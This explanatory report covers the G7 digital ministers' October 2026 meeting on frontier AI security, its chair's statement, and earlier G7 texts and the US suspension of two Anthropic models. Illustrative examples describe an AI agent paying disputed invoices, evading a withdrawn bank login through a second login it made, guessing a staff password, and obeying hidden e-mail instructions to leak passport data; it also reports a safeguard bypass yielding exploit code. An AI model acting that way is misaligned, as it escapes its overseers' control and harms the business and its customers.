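# The G7 digital and technology ministers' meeting on AI safety, October 2026

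## What is the G7, and what can its digital ministers decide?

On 20 October 2026, the G7's digital and technology ministers met online to discuss the risks of the most capable AI models, including misuse by people and unwanted behaviour by the models themselves. France chaired the meeting and afterwards issued a statement supporting a coordinated approach, including sharing information about risks and incidents.

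The G7 (Group of Seven) is an informal group of wealthy countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The European Union also takes part. The G7 cannot make law, so what its ministers agree matters only as far as each government acts on it at home. The kind of text they issue is an early sign of how firmly they have agreed.

### An informal group with a yearly chair

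The group began in 1975, after the first oil crisis, when the leaders of six countries met at Rambouillet near Paris. Canada joined the following year and the European Commission in 1977. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over its invasion of Crimea. *France's action in the G7* (2025), published by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, says the G7 has no legal existence, no permanent secretariat and, strictly speaking, no official members. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., adds that the group has no formal powers and exists mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views.

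One of the seven countries holds the presidency each calendar year. That country hosts the leaders' summit, organizes the ministerial and technical meetings, sets the priorities, provides the resources and decides which outside countries to invite. Italy held the presidency in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The EU sends the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission to the summit but never holds the presidency.

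The G7 has no permanent staff, so a project that one presidency starts survives only if the next one takes it up. France had about ten weeks left in its presidency when the digital ministers met in October. The lack of staff is also why G7 documents so often mention the OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly rich countries with a large research staff. In 2026, for example, the OECD helped the digital ministers develop a tool that small firms can use to test how ready they are for AI.

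The G7 divides each year's work into tracks, each led by ministers with the same portfolio. France set up seven for 2026 (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs), with almost 60 working groups of officials under them. According to the French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026*, each track does technical work that feeds into the leaders' summit. The leaders' personal advisers, called sherpas, prepare the summit itself.

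The G7's ministerial tracks continue after the leaders' summit. The Treasury's calendar for 2026 listed meetings of finance ministers in Washington at the turn of August and September and in Bangkok in October. Canada held its summit in June 2025, and the ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology met in Montreal on 8 and 9 December and adopted a declaration, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025). The October 2026 meeting similarly followed up on a ministerial meeting in May and the summit in June.

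| Date in 2026 | Who met | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Digital and technology ministers, Paris | Ministerial declaration |
| 15–17 June | Leaders, Evian | Joint statements, one of them on AI |
| 20 October | Digital and technology ministers, online | Chair's statement |
| 9–10 November | Foreign ministers, Paris | Joint declaration |

Leaders can endorse work that ministers finish in May when they meet in June, but after an October ministers' meeting the next summit is not until the following year, under a different presidency with its own priorities.

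### What each kind of text commits members to

A leaders' statement carries the most political weight, because heads of government can instruct every part of their administrations. In the Evian statement on AI, the leaders promised to have financial authorities and cybersecurity specialists study what frontier AI models could mean for jobs, productivity and financial stability, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A digital minister could not have given that order, because most of those people work outside the minister's department.

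A ministerial declaration is also a joint text, issued at a lower level. The one from May 2026 opens "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", and the meeting adopted it as its outcome document (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting*, 2026). Every member has to accept the wording, so the strength of the commitment varies from sentence to sentence and depends largely on the verbs. In the published text (G7, 2026), the ministers "support" a common set of principles for protecting minors online. They "will initiate discussions" to make different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They only "note" France's efforts to compile an overview of good practice on the digital sector's use of energy and resources, which does not commit them to anything.

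A chair's statement is weaker still, at least on paper. The presidency, or whoever chairs the meeting, issues it in its own name as a summary of what happened. For example, only the two co-chairs signed the *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (Khoury and MacSween, 2025), issued under Canada's presidency. The form also affects the wording of the October 2026 text. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which draws on the Japanese government's provisional translation, attributes the point that frontier AI carries global risks to the French presidency, not to the ministers together.

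A presidency may issue a chair's statement because members could not agree on a joint text, or because a short online meeting leaves no time to negotiate one line by line. It is unclear which reason applied in October 2026. Canada used both forms at its 2025 summit, where a chair's statement covered the whole meeting and the leaders issued separate joint statements on particular subjects, including AI, as the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Alignment of G7 Joint Statements with B7 Recommendations* (2025) shows. G7 foreign ministers were still able to agree on a joint text three weeks after the October meeting, when they issued a declaration that criticized China by name for supplying Russia, according to 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言 中国の対ロ支援を非難、台湾東方の活動に懸念 拉致の即時解決も要求* (2026).

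None of the three kinds of text is legally binding, though a government that ignores its own promise risks embarrassment and some loss of trust among its partners. Digital ministers can settle on a shared vocabulary, endorse principles, commission a tool or a study, and start talks among officials. In May 2026 they backed common terms for how "open" an AI model is, the principles on minors, the OECD tool for small firms, and further talks among national experts on detecting AI-generated content. They could not have ordered an AI company to report an incident or fined it for failing to do so. That requires a law in each member's own jurisdiction and an agency with the power to apply it.

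Digital ministers often do not run that agency either. Cybersecurity centres, financial supervisors and diplomats have their own G7 channels, which is one reason France in October raised the option of a dedicated group of senior officials.

Non-binding texts can still lead to binding rules. The French foreign ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and with advancing the 2021 OECD agreement on international taxation. France was preparing to take the G7 chair, so the ministry had every reason to choose flattering examples, but the two cases do show the usual route. The G7's large economies agreed on a common position, a body with staff and a wider membership worked out the details, and national parliaments and regulators then had to turn those details into rules. If any of these steps is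 missing, the G7 text remains non-binding.

### Five terms, and one small travel agency

The October discussion used a few terms that sound alike and overlap. Suppose a travel agency with six employees lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own as well as answering questions) read its e-mail, book hotels and pay invoices.

The agent runs on a *frontier AI model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one at its launch on 9 June 2026. As more capable models are released, a model can leave the category without changing. Engineers usually distinguish the model, meaning the trained network, from the system around it, which includes its tools, passwords and safeguards. The October statement uses "frontier AI model" for both, which is convenient for policy because a model cannot take actions such as paying an invoice without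 the access that the surrounding system provides.

*Unintended behaviour.* The owner asks the agent to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices before the weekend. The agent takes the instruction literally and pays all of them, including three that a colleague had marked as disputed. Neither the developer nor the user wanted this, and no attacker was involved.

The owner notices and withdraws the agent's access to the bank account, but the agent carries on paying through a second login that it had created earlier to save time. This is *loss of control*, because people can no longer direct, correct or stop the agent, at least until somebody finds that login. For a travel agency, this means losing money for an afternoon. The worry about frontier models is that a more capable system with access to more important things might be much harder to stop. Unintended behaviour can lead to loss of control,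 but most of it does not. If the payments had ended when the owner withdrew access, it would have been an ordinary malfunction.

*Misuse* occurs when a model does what its user wants and the user intends harm. For example, a fraudster asks a model to write an invoice in the style of a hotel that the agency often books, with a different account number. In their May declaration, the ministers singled out malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as areas of concern.

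An *AI incident* is any of these events that causes harm or nearly does. If the bank blocks the fraudster's payment, the agency loses nothing, but an AI incident has still happened. Including near misses makes the category far larger. It also makes incidents harder to count, because a near miss seldom gives anyone a reason to complain.

In computer security, *unauthorized access* means entering a computer system without permission. If the agent cannot open a hotel's booking page and guesses a staff password to get in, that is unauthorized access through unintended behaviour. It is misuse if a thief has a model guess the same password. The hotel's logs may look the same in both cases, and the hotel may not be able to tell that an AI system was involved.

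### "AI safety" and "AI security"

The official agenda item on 20 October was "AI security". Much of the press, and many people who work on these risks, would call the subject "AI safety".

In computing, security usually means protection against someone who wants to steal data, break a service or get past a restriction. Safety means preventing harm from any cause, including accidents. The disputed invoices are a safety problem but not a security problem. The theft of a company's unreleased model is a security problem, and also becomes a safety problem if the thief does something dangerous with it.

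Misuse falls under both headings. In June 2026, B.T. reported, the US government had learned of ways around some of the safeguards in Fable 5. One of the model's safeguards is there to stop people from using it to find weaknesses in other software. A gap in a safeguard of that kind is a security flaw in Anthropic's product, and what comes through the gap is misuse, which safety researchers have studied for years. (Anthropic called the flaw minor.)

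Governments do not keep to the textbook distinction between AI safety and AI security. According to 春夏冬, the October item on "AI security" also covered unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, a central concern of AI safety. In May the ministers had put design flaws, which need no attacker, under the heading "Promoting Secure AI". The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists that part of the declaration as "AI safety". The UK government's press release from the day of the declaration, *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026), promises "safe AI growth" in its full headline and "secure" systems in its text.

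Habit probably explains most of the difference in wording between the press and the agenda. The British government made "AI safety" a familiar phrase with its 2023 summit of that name at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Other official texts have also used "security". A week before the October meeting, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership on AI security, announced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Journalists had less reason to switch. When Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described talks with other G7 governments in September about a new international organization, BNN Bloomberg's headline was *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

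Translation further blurs the line between safety and security. French commonly uses *sécurité* for both, so L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) reported the same news about Solomon as a story about "sécurité de l'IA". Japanese has two words, and 春夏冬 used both: *anzen*, the ordinary word for safety, in the headline, and the English loanword *sekyuriti* for the agenda item.

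## What did the ministers say and agree on 20 October 2026?

The clearest shared position in the chair's statement is that G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding the risks of frontier AI models and sharing information about incidents. Most of the rest only describes what the ministers discussed. Some press accounts also described talks on rapid reporting of cyberattacks, which the statement does not clearly mention.

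### Two agenda items and two guest lists

France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the meeting. Anne Le Hénanff held that post when the digital ministers met in Paris in May, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* (2026). The agenda had two items, "AI security" and protecting minors online. All seven members, the EU and the OECD took part in both. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the second, so no outside government was present for the discussion of frontier AI.

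Japan sent Hisayuki Fujii, its minister for internal affairs and communications. In May it had sent Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister in the same ministry, one rank below. The higher rank may not mean much, since an online meeting is easier for a minister to attend than one in Paris. The chair's statement refers to "ministers and representatives", which suggests that not every member sent a minister, though the phrase may only be meant to cover the European Commission.

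France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks that young people face online, and discussions about launching it are to follow. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, three of the five guests, had already supported the G7 leaders' call for safer digital spaces for young people (*青少年のためのより安全なデジタル空間に関する首脳による呼びかけ*).

### The verbs in the chair's statement

France issued a chair's statement covering only the first agenda item. On 21 October, Japan's communications ministry published the results of the meeting and a provisional Japanese translation of the statement, titled roughly "Chair's Statement of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting on the Security of Frontier AI Models". The Japanese editor 春夏冬 went through the translation point by point, including a footnote. The verbs in the translation vary considerably in strength.

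| Subject | What the chair recorded |
|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | Participants "emphasized" them |
| Global nature of the opportunities and risks | France, as chair, "recognized" it |
| Steps that developers could take | Ministers and representatives "discussed" them |
| Coordinated approach to risks and incidents | Members "need" one |
| The G7's own role in coordination | Participants "emphasized" it |
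| Work by existing organizations | It would be "useful" to draw on it |
| High-level group | Members "were able to consider" it as one option |

None of these verbs commits a member to doing anything. Even "need", the strongest, only expresses a judgement about what members should do. In this respect the October text is weaker than the May declaration, in which the ministers promised some further talks.

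A provisional translation is an unreliable basis for very fine distinctions. In the passage on the high-level group, for example, the Japanese text uses *kaihatsu*, which normally means developing a product or a technology, where the original probably has "developments" in the sense of events. The translation probably preserves the broad difference between "discussed" and "need", but it may not preserve the exact meaning of "recognized".

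### Two families of risk

The chair began with the benefits, saying that rapid progress in AI and its large-scale use could bring "transformative opportunities", with higher productivity, better public services and advances in science and medicine. G7 texts on AI usually include a passage like this. In their May declaration, the ministers had likewise said that governments should deal with the risks in a way that promotes innovation.

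France then divided the risks into two categories. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious actors, for which the chair named malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, as the ministers had in May. Governments usually add nuclear weapons to that list and abbreviate it to CBRN, but neither G7 text does. This may be because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material, which a model cannot supply.

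Cybersecurity therefore comes up in both families. Suppose a fraudster sends the travel agency an e-mail containing hidden instructions, and the agency's AI agent follows them and forwards customers' passport details. The fraudster has exploited a weakness in the AI system itself, which is a cybersecurity problem of the first family. If the fraudster instead asks a model to write a program that breaks into the agency's booking database, that is misuse, which can happen even if the agency doesn't use AI.

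The two cases call for different responses. In the hidden-instructions case, the developer has to repair the agent, and every other business that uses it needs a warning. In the break-in case, the agency has to repair its database, and the developer of the model may be able to close the fraudster's account. A government passing on news of an incident would ideally say which kind it was, but it may not know early on.

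The chair wrote cautiously that unintended AI behaviour *could* lead to people losing control of a system, without saying how likely this is. Even so, the G7 governments discussed the possibility as an ordinary agenda item, next to cybersecurity.

### Why France called the risks global

France argued that countries should act jointly because the development, deployment and effects of frontier AI models cross borders, which makes both the opportunities and the risks "inherently global". For example, a company may train a model in one country and sell access to a customer in a second, who uses it to attack a hospital in a third. The hospital's government can investigate the attack, but it may have no authority over the customer or the company.

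This is a good argument for cooperation, but it supports more than one kind. In Japan, as 春夏冬 notes, Communist Party members of parliament have asked the government to urge other countries to pause or ban development of the most advanced AI. They could start from the same premise, since a pause in one country would achieve little if development continued elsewhere. The G7 ministers discussed how to manage the risks across borders while development continues.

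The premise also applies to countries that did not attend. Participants emphasized that the G7 has a "unique role" as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate on the security of frontier models. Such coordination covers only part of a worldwide problem, so the claim is more modest than the word "global" might suggest.

### What developers could do, and when

According to the chair, the discussion showed that the members' jurisdictions were already converging on several approaches. 春夏冬's account does not specify these approaches. The members govern AI differently. The EU, for instance, regulates the developers of general-purpose models by law, while Japan relies largely on voluntary measures.

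On this basis, the ministers and representatives discussed "appropriate measures" that providers of frontier models could take to identify, assess and reduce risks. The measures would apply at every stage of development, and the chair specified that this includes the time before and during a model's deployment and market launch.

The words about the earlier stage matter because some mistakes are hard to undo after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or switch the model off. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone may have a copy, and the company cannot recall them all. A model can also cause harm during the developer's own tests, which checks that began only on the day of release would miss.

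The passage is much less specific about what developers should do. 春夏冬 reports no list of tests and no threshold at which a developer would have to delay a release. The word "appropriate" leaves these open to judgement, and the chair did not say whether the developer or a regulator should decide. No developer was among the participants.

### A coordinated and convergent approach to incidents

In the firmest part of their statement, the ministers said that G7 members need a "coordinated and convergent" approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information on risks and incidents related to frontier models. "Coordinated" means that governments act together, while the looser "convergent" allows each government to keep its own rules as long as they grow more alike.

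Before governments can share information about an incident, they have to identify it, which means noticing that an AI system played a part. They also need shared definitions to understand incidents in a comparable way. If one government counts near misses and another counts only actual harm, the first will seem to have a far worse problem.

The approach is among G7 members, so governments would share information with each other. If an AI agent broke into a hotel's booking system, the hotel would report to its national authority rather than to the G7, if domestic law required that or if it chose to. The authority would then decide whether to inform its counterparts abroad, which is the step the G7 text concerns. Governments will have little to exchange if companies do not report to them.

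The chair also left the practical questions unsettled. 春夏冬's account contains no deadline, common form, list of contact points or confidentiality rule. A report about an unrepaired weakness in a widely used model would help defenders, but it would also help attackers if it leaked. Without a confidentiality rule, a developer may hesitate to give such a report to one government if seven others will see it.

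### Existing bodies or a new one

For the practical work, France pointed to organizations that already exist. The chair considered it useful to draw on the work of members' national institutions and of international bodies, in voluntary collaboration with developers and independent experts. The statement names several:

- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI models
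- standards organizations, in particular ISO and IEC, which work worldwide, and ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, which are European
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers publish how they follow a voluntary code of conduct

The network can help governments test models in comparable ways, and standards organizations can turn good practice into detailed specifications. CEN and CENELEC also write standards that support the EU's AI Act, so some of the work on the G7's list could gain legal weight in Europe even though the statement has none. None of the four entries is an emergency service that a government could call during an attack.

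Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea of an international AI safety organization with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to The Canadian Press. The October statement did not announce one. The closest option it mentions is a dedicated high-level group that would link the separate G7 tracks when a serious problem develops quickly and cuts across several fields. Members "were able to consider" this group among several ways to strengthen coordination, but they did not decide to set it up. It is unclear whether Solomon had such a group in mind or wanted a separate organization with its own staff.

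春夏冬 sees the preference for existing work as an advantage for Japan. A new international body would have started a contest over its design and leadership, whereas Japan can bring in the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023, as it stands. The chair also named that process and the May declaration as the basis for the closer cooperation the ministers explored. There is a practical case for building on existing work, because a new organization would need money, staff and a mandate, and France had little time left to negotiate them. But the existing bodies developed around testing, standards and transparency, and it is unclear whether they can handle incidents that unfold within hours.

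### What Japan offered

Fujii told the other participants that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models. The minister also described the Hiroshima AI Process as a common foundation for international AI governance and said it should respond nimbly to new risks and technical progress. Japan then offered three contributions:

1. It would cooperate on safety with other G7 countries, the OECD and others, for example by assessing risks and sharing information.
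2. It would use the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to spread the G7's values around the world.
3. It would work with like-minded countries and the Global South to build an "ecosystem" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

The first offer matches the chair's passage on risks and incidents most closely, and it is the one most worth following. Japan can supply information as well as receive it, and a government that voluntarily reports its own incidents makes it easier for others to do the same. But 春夏冬 doesn't specify what Japan would share or with which agency.

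The second offer concerns the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. It began in May 2024 and had 70 members by August 2026 (69 countries and the EU). Japan can use it to take G7 ideas to governments outside the G7. However, 春夏冬 points out that having more supporters does not by itself lead to more reporting by developers.

The third is partly industrial policy. Japan has been using similar language with the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN, where it promotes "vertical AI", built for a particular industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Selling trustworthy products abroad is different from telling other governments about an incident, though such products may well be safer.

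On protecting minors, Fujii described how Japan is working to improve digital literacy among children and adults to help counter false information and online abuse. The minister promised to keep working closely with the other G7 members on children's rights and healthy development.

Japanese and French officials discussed AI security and the protection of minors again in Tokyo on 5 November, along with mobile networks and quantum technology, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). It was the 24th round of a regular dialogue on communications policy, and the first in almost two years. The dialogue predates the G7 discussion, but talks between two members could plausibly settle details that eight participants could not settle in one online meeting.

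### Rapid reporting in the press and in the text

Wire reports of the October meeting said that the ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation and discussed rapid reporting of, and response to, cyberattacks involving advanced AI. The first claim is fair but slightly generous, since the chair's wording is that the ministers *explored* ways to strengthen cooperation. They found a coordinated approach necessary but left open what it should consist of.

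The second part, rapid reporting of and response to cyberattacks, is harder to trace. Neither appears in 春夏冬's account of the statement or in its account of Fujii's remarks, which draws on the Japanese ministry's own release. The account of the statement includes even the G7 channels listed in the footnote, so it would probably have mentioned a commitment to report attacks quickly.

There are two likely explanations. A minister or an official may have told journalists about a point from the discussion that France did not put in the statement. Or a reporter may have combined several passages from the text. The chair mentioned malicious cyber activity, called for information sharing on incidents and raised the option of a high-level group for serious and fast-moving events. In one sentence, those passages sound much like rapid reporting of AI cyberattacks.

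It is unclear which explanation is right. Information sharing can mean exchanging lessons at a meeting every few months, while rapid reporting means sending a warning within hours or days, often before anyone knows exactly what happened, to an office that is ready to receive it. If the ministers did discuss rapid reporting, they were considering a much more demanding kind of cooperation than the one for which the chair recorded support. The press reports describe a discussion and do not show that any government agreed to a deadline.

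## What had the G7 already promised on advanced AI?

The G7 had promised very little specifically about frontier models. In December 2025 its digital ministers treated AI mainly as a source of growth. In May 2026 they made secure AI their first priority, and in June the leaders asked finance officials and cybersecurity experts to look at frontier models. None of the texts from these meetings mentions loss of control, AI incidents or safety measures before a model's release, all of which came up in October. Between the May and June meetings, a US order cut America's allies off from two of the most advanced American models, so the leaders at Evian had to discuss access to AI as well as its dangers.

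### Montréal, December 2025: AI for growth

The AI chapter of the G7's Montréal declaration (G7, 2025) is titled "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" and is mostly about getting more businesses and public offices to use AI. Canada launched a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI and a toolkit to help them use it responsibly. The ministers planned to connect students with AI skills to companies. A new G7 AI Network brought together the officials in charge of AI in the public sector, who began work on a catalogue of open-source tools that governments could share.

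The ministers discussed risk mostly as an obstacle to adoption. They saw a "need to increase trust in AI systems" and encouraged the OECD to help users understand the reports that developers publish under the Hiroshima AI Process. They did not mention frontier models or misuse. The declaration's long chapter on security concerns supply chains, computer chips and connected devices such as routers and cameras. A toolkit can help a small firm choose and supervise an AI product, but only the developer can repair a fault in the underlying model.

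The leaders had set this direction at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 commitments in their statement on AI, more than a third of the summit's total, and found that only eight recognized any risk. The researchers consider this a deliberate move away from the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, where the leaders had emphasized the risks more.

### Paris, May 2026: secure AI becomes the first priority

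Less than six months after Montréal, the ministers put "ensuring that AI is secure" first in a numbered list of priorities. They recognized that AI systems may carry risks from "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and that malicious actors may misuse them. They still pursued growth, and one stated purpose of their main new project on risk was "driving adoption of AI".

That project was a series of talks on risk assessment frameworks, the procedures for deciding which harms to test a model for and how much risk is too much. Two developers might both report a low risk that their model would help a fraudster break into a hotel's booking system, even though one had security experts try for a month and the other ran an automated test in an afternoon. A government that reads only the ratings cannot tell which model is safer. The ministers wanted to improve "mutual understanding and comparability"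 of such frameworks, with help from the OECD and the international network of government bodies that test AI. They said the talks would begin under France's presidency, but did not promise a common standard or set a date for a result.

In May, the ministers mentioned AI agents only in the chapter on energy and resources, where they noted a French policy paper on how organizations deploy and adopt agents. Unintended behaviour matters most in agents, because they can act on a mistake before anyone has read their output.

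The news coverage was mostly about other subjects. CP24's report on the outcome of months of negotiations, *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), did not mention secure AI in its headline. The G7's cybersecurity agencies, which have their own working group, addressed AI security more directly. In a declaration under the French presidency, they called for stronger international cooperation on AI-related cyber threats, according to CADE's *European Commission welcomes G7 declaration on AI and cybersecurity risks*.

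### The US order of 12 June

On 9 June, eleven days after the Paris meeting, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organizations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which described the order as unprecedented. Anthropic could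 not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could also reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from foreign users.

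Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. A case for the order would probably have rested on what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. An official who saw one way around Fable 5's safeguards might reasonably have worried about others that unlocked more of the model's abilities. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

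The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June the US government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing Mythos 5 with the government on behalf of its remaining American and international partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention those partners separately. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

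Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised designated US government partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the partners could test them before a broad release. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.

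By July, one developer, Anthropic, had made promises to Washington about checks before release and information about incidents, both of which the G7 ministers would take up in October. Anthropic made no matching promises to the other G7 governments in that announcement. Britain was better placed than most because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

A second order of this kind could hurt allies more than the first. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave them a reason to want the order lifted. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since told AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A company with such controls could cut off foreign users without cutting off Americans.

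### Evian, June 2026: one paragraph and a working lunch

The summit opened three days after the order. France's president listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, none of them about AI alone (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). The text that the press reported as a joint statement on AI is a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

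In that paragraph the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the G7 cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, to "enhance information sharing" and identify good practice. They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing G7 groups. The leaders set no deadline, did not ask anyone to report back, and gave the digital ministers no task.

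The statement on growth started with finance, where the cyber expert group had already done some work. The previous October, HM Treasury (2025), Britain's finance ministry, had published a statement by the group encouraging governments to follow developments in AI and deal with the cybersecurity risks early. Mythos was built to find flaws in code so that defenders could repair them, but by June security experts feared that attackers could use it on the same systems, the Australian technology news site iTnews reported.

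Macron told the press about a more ambitious plan that is not in the growth statement. He said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform through which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about the effects on cybersecurity. Ministers were to finalize the work in September. The Canadian Press reported that Canada's AI minister spoke with G7 counterparts on 22 September, which may have been part of the same effort. The October ministers' meeting was at least a partial follow-up, but it produced no platform.

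### "Trusted partners" and the allies' weak hand

The US order also prompted the leaders to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. According to iTnews, the partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The scheme could have given them access despite the June restrictions.

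The leaders did not put it in their growth statement, and it does not appear in 春夏冬's account of the October text. It is unclear whether governments took it further in private. The most urgent reason for it ended on 30 June, when the United States lifted the controls, but the underlying problem remained because the United States had shown that it could withdraw a frontier model from its allies in an evening.

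Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew that lesson in Dublin on the way to Evian, saying that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode had shown how vulnerable Europe, Canada and others would be if they lost access to advanced models.

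Dependence on American AI weakens these governments' bargaining position on safety. If one of them wants American developers to submit models for testing before release, or to report incidents within a day, it can pass a law, but the law gives it leverage only while a developer wants to sell in that country and the US government allows it to. The government can also ask Washington for help, but it would be doing so while asking Washington not to cut off access. This may be one reason why the October text relies on voluntary collaboration with developers, although several members, including Japan, prefer voluntary measures anyway.

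The allies have some leverage, because American companies want foreign customers and the EU already regulates general-purpose models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the technology executives at Evian that European use of the best models served both sides, since "our financial systems are interconnected". An attack on a poorly defended European bank could also cause losses in New York.

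Several governments were also trying to reduce their dependence on the largest AI companies. In early June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative, and the European Commission proposed measures to boost European AI. The organizers of the Evian lunch invited smaller developers such as Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The G7 Research Group concluded that members intend to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation. Homegrown models will take years to catch up, if they do, and until then the allies need American cooperation for both access and safety.

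### What changed between May and October

The wording of the three 2026 texts shows how the G7's view of frontier risk developed. The October entries are translations from Japanese, not exact quotations.

| Subject | Ministers, 29 May | Leaders, 17 June | Chair, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text covers | "AI systems and models" | "frontier artificial intelligence models" | Frontier AI models and systems |
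| Risks from the AI itself | "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities" | "potential risks arising from artificial intelligence" | Cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control |
| Misuse | "misused by malicious actors" | Not mentioned | Misuse by malicious actors |
| Sharing knowledge | "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" | "enhance information sharing" | A coordinated and convergent approach to sharing information on risks and incidents |
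| What developers do | "responsible approaches to development, design and broad adoption" | Not mentioned | Measures at all stages, including before deployment and market launch |

The October text's passages on benefits and misuse closely match those in the May text, so France probably used the May text as its starting point. The differences elsewhere are therefore more likely to be deliberate.

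The largest difference is *loss of control*. The ministers had not mentioned in May that people might become unable to stop a system. The term "design flaws" suggests faults that the developer can find and repair, whereas unintended behaviour may occur even when nobody can point to a faulty part. Read generously, "design flaws" could already include such behaviour.

The word *incidents* marks a shift in the G7's attention from forecasts to actual events. Risk assessment frameworks help a government judge what a model might do, but not find out that an agent has just broken into a hotel's booking system. In June, the leaders asked for more information sharing, but only from the financial sector's cyber experts and only "as appropriate". In October, the chair recorded a need for it among G7 members generally.

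In the first point of its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 had already asked developers to identify and reduce risks before putting a system on the market. The wording is very similar to that of the *measures before release* that its ministers set out in October. The G7 spent much of the time in between promoting adoption, and the measures are new only compared with its texts from the preceding year.

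## What had AI models done that made unintended behaviour a concern?

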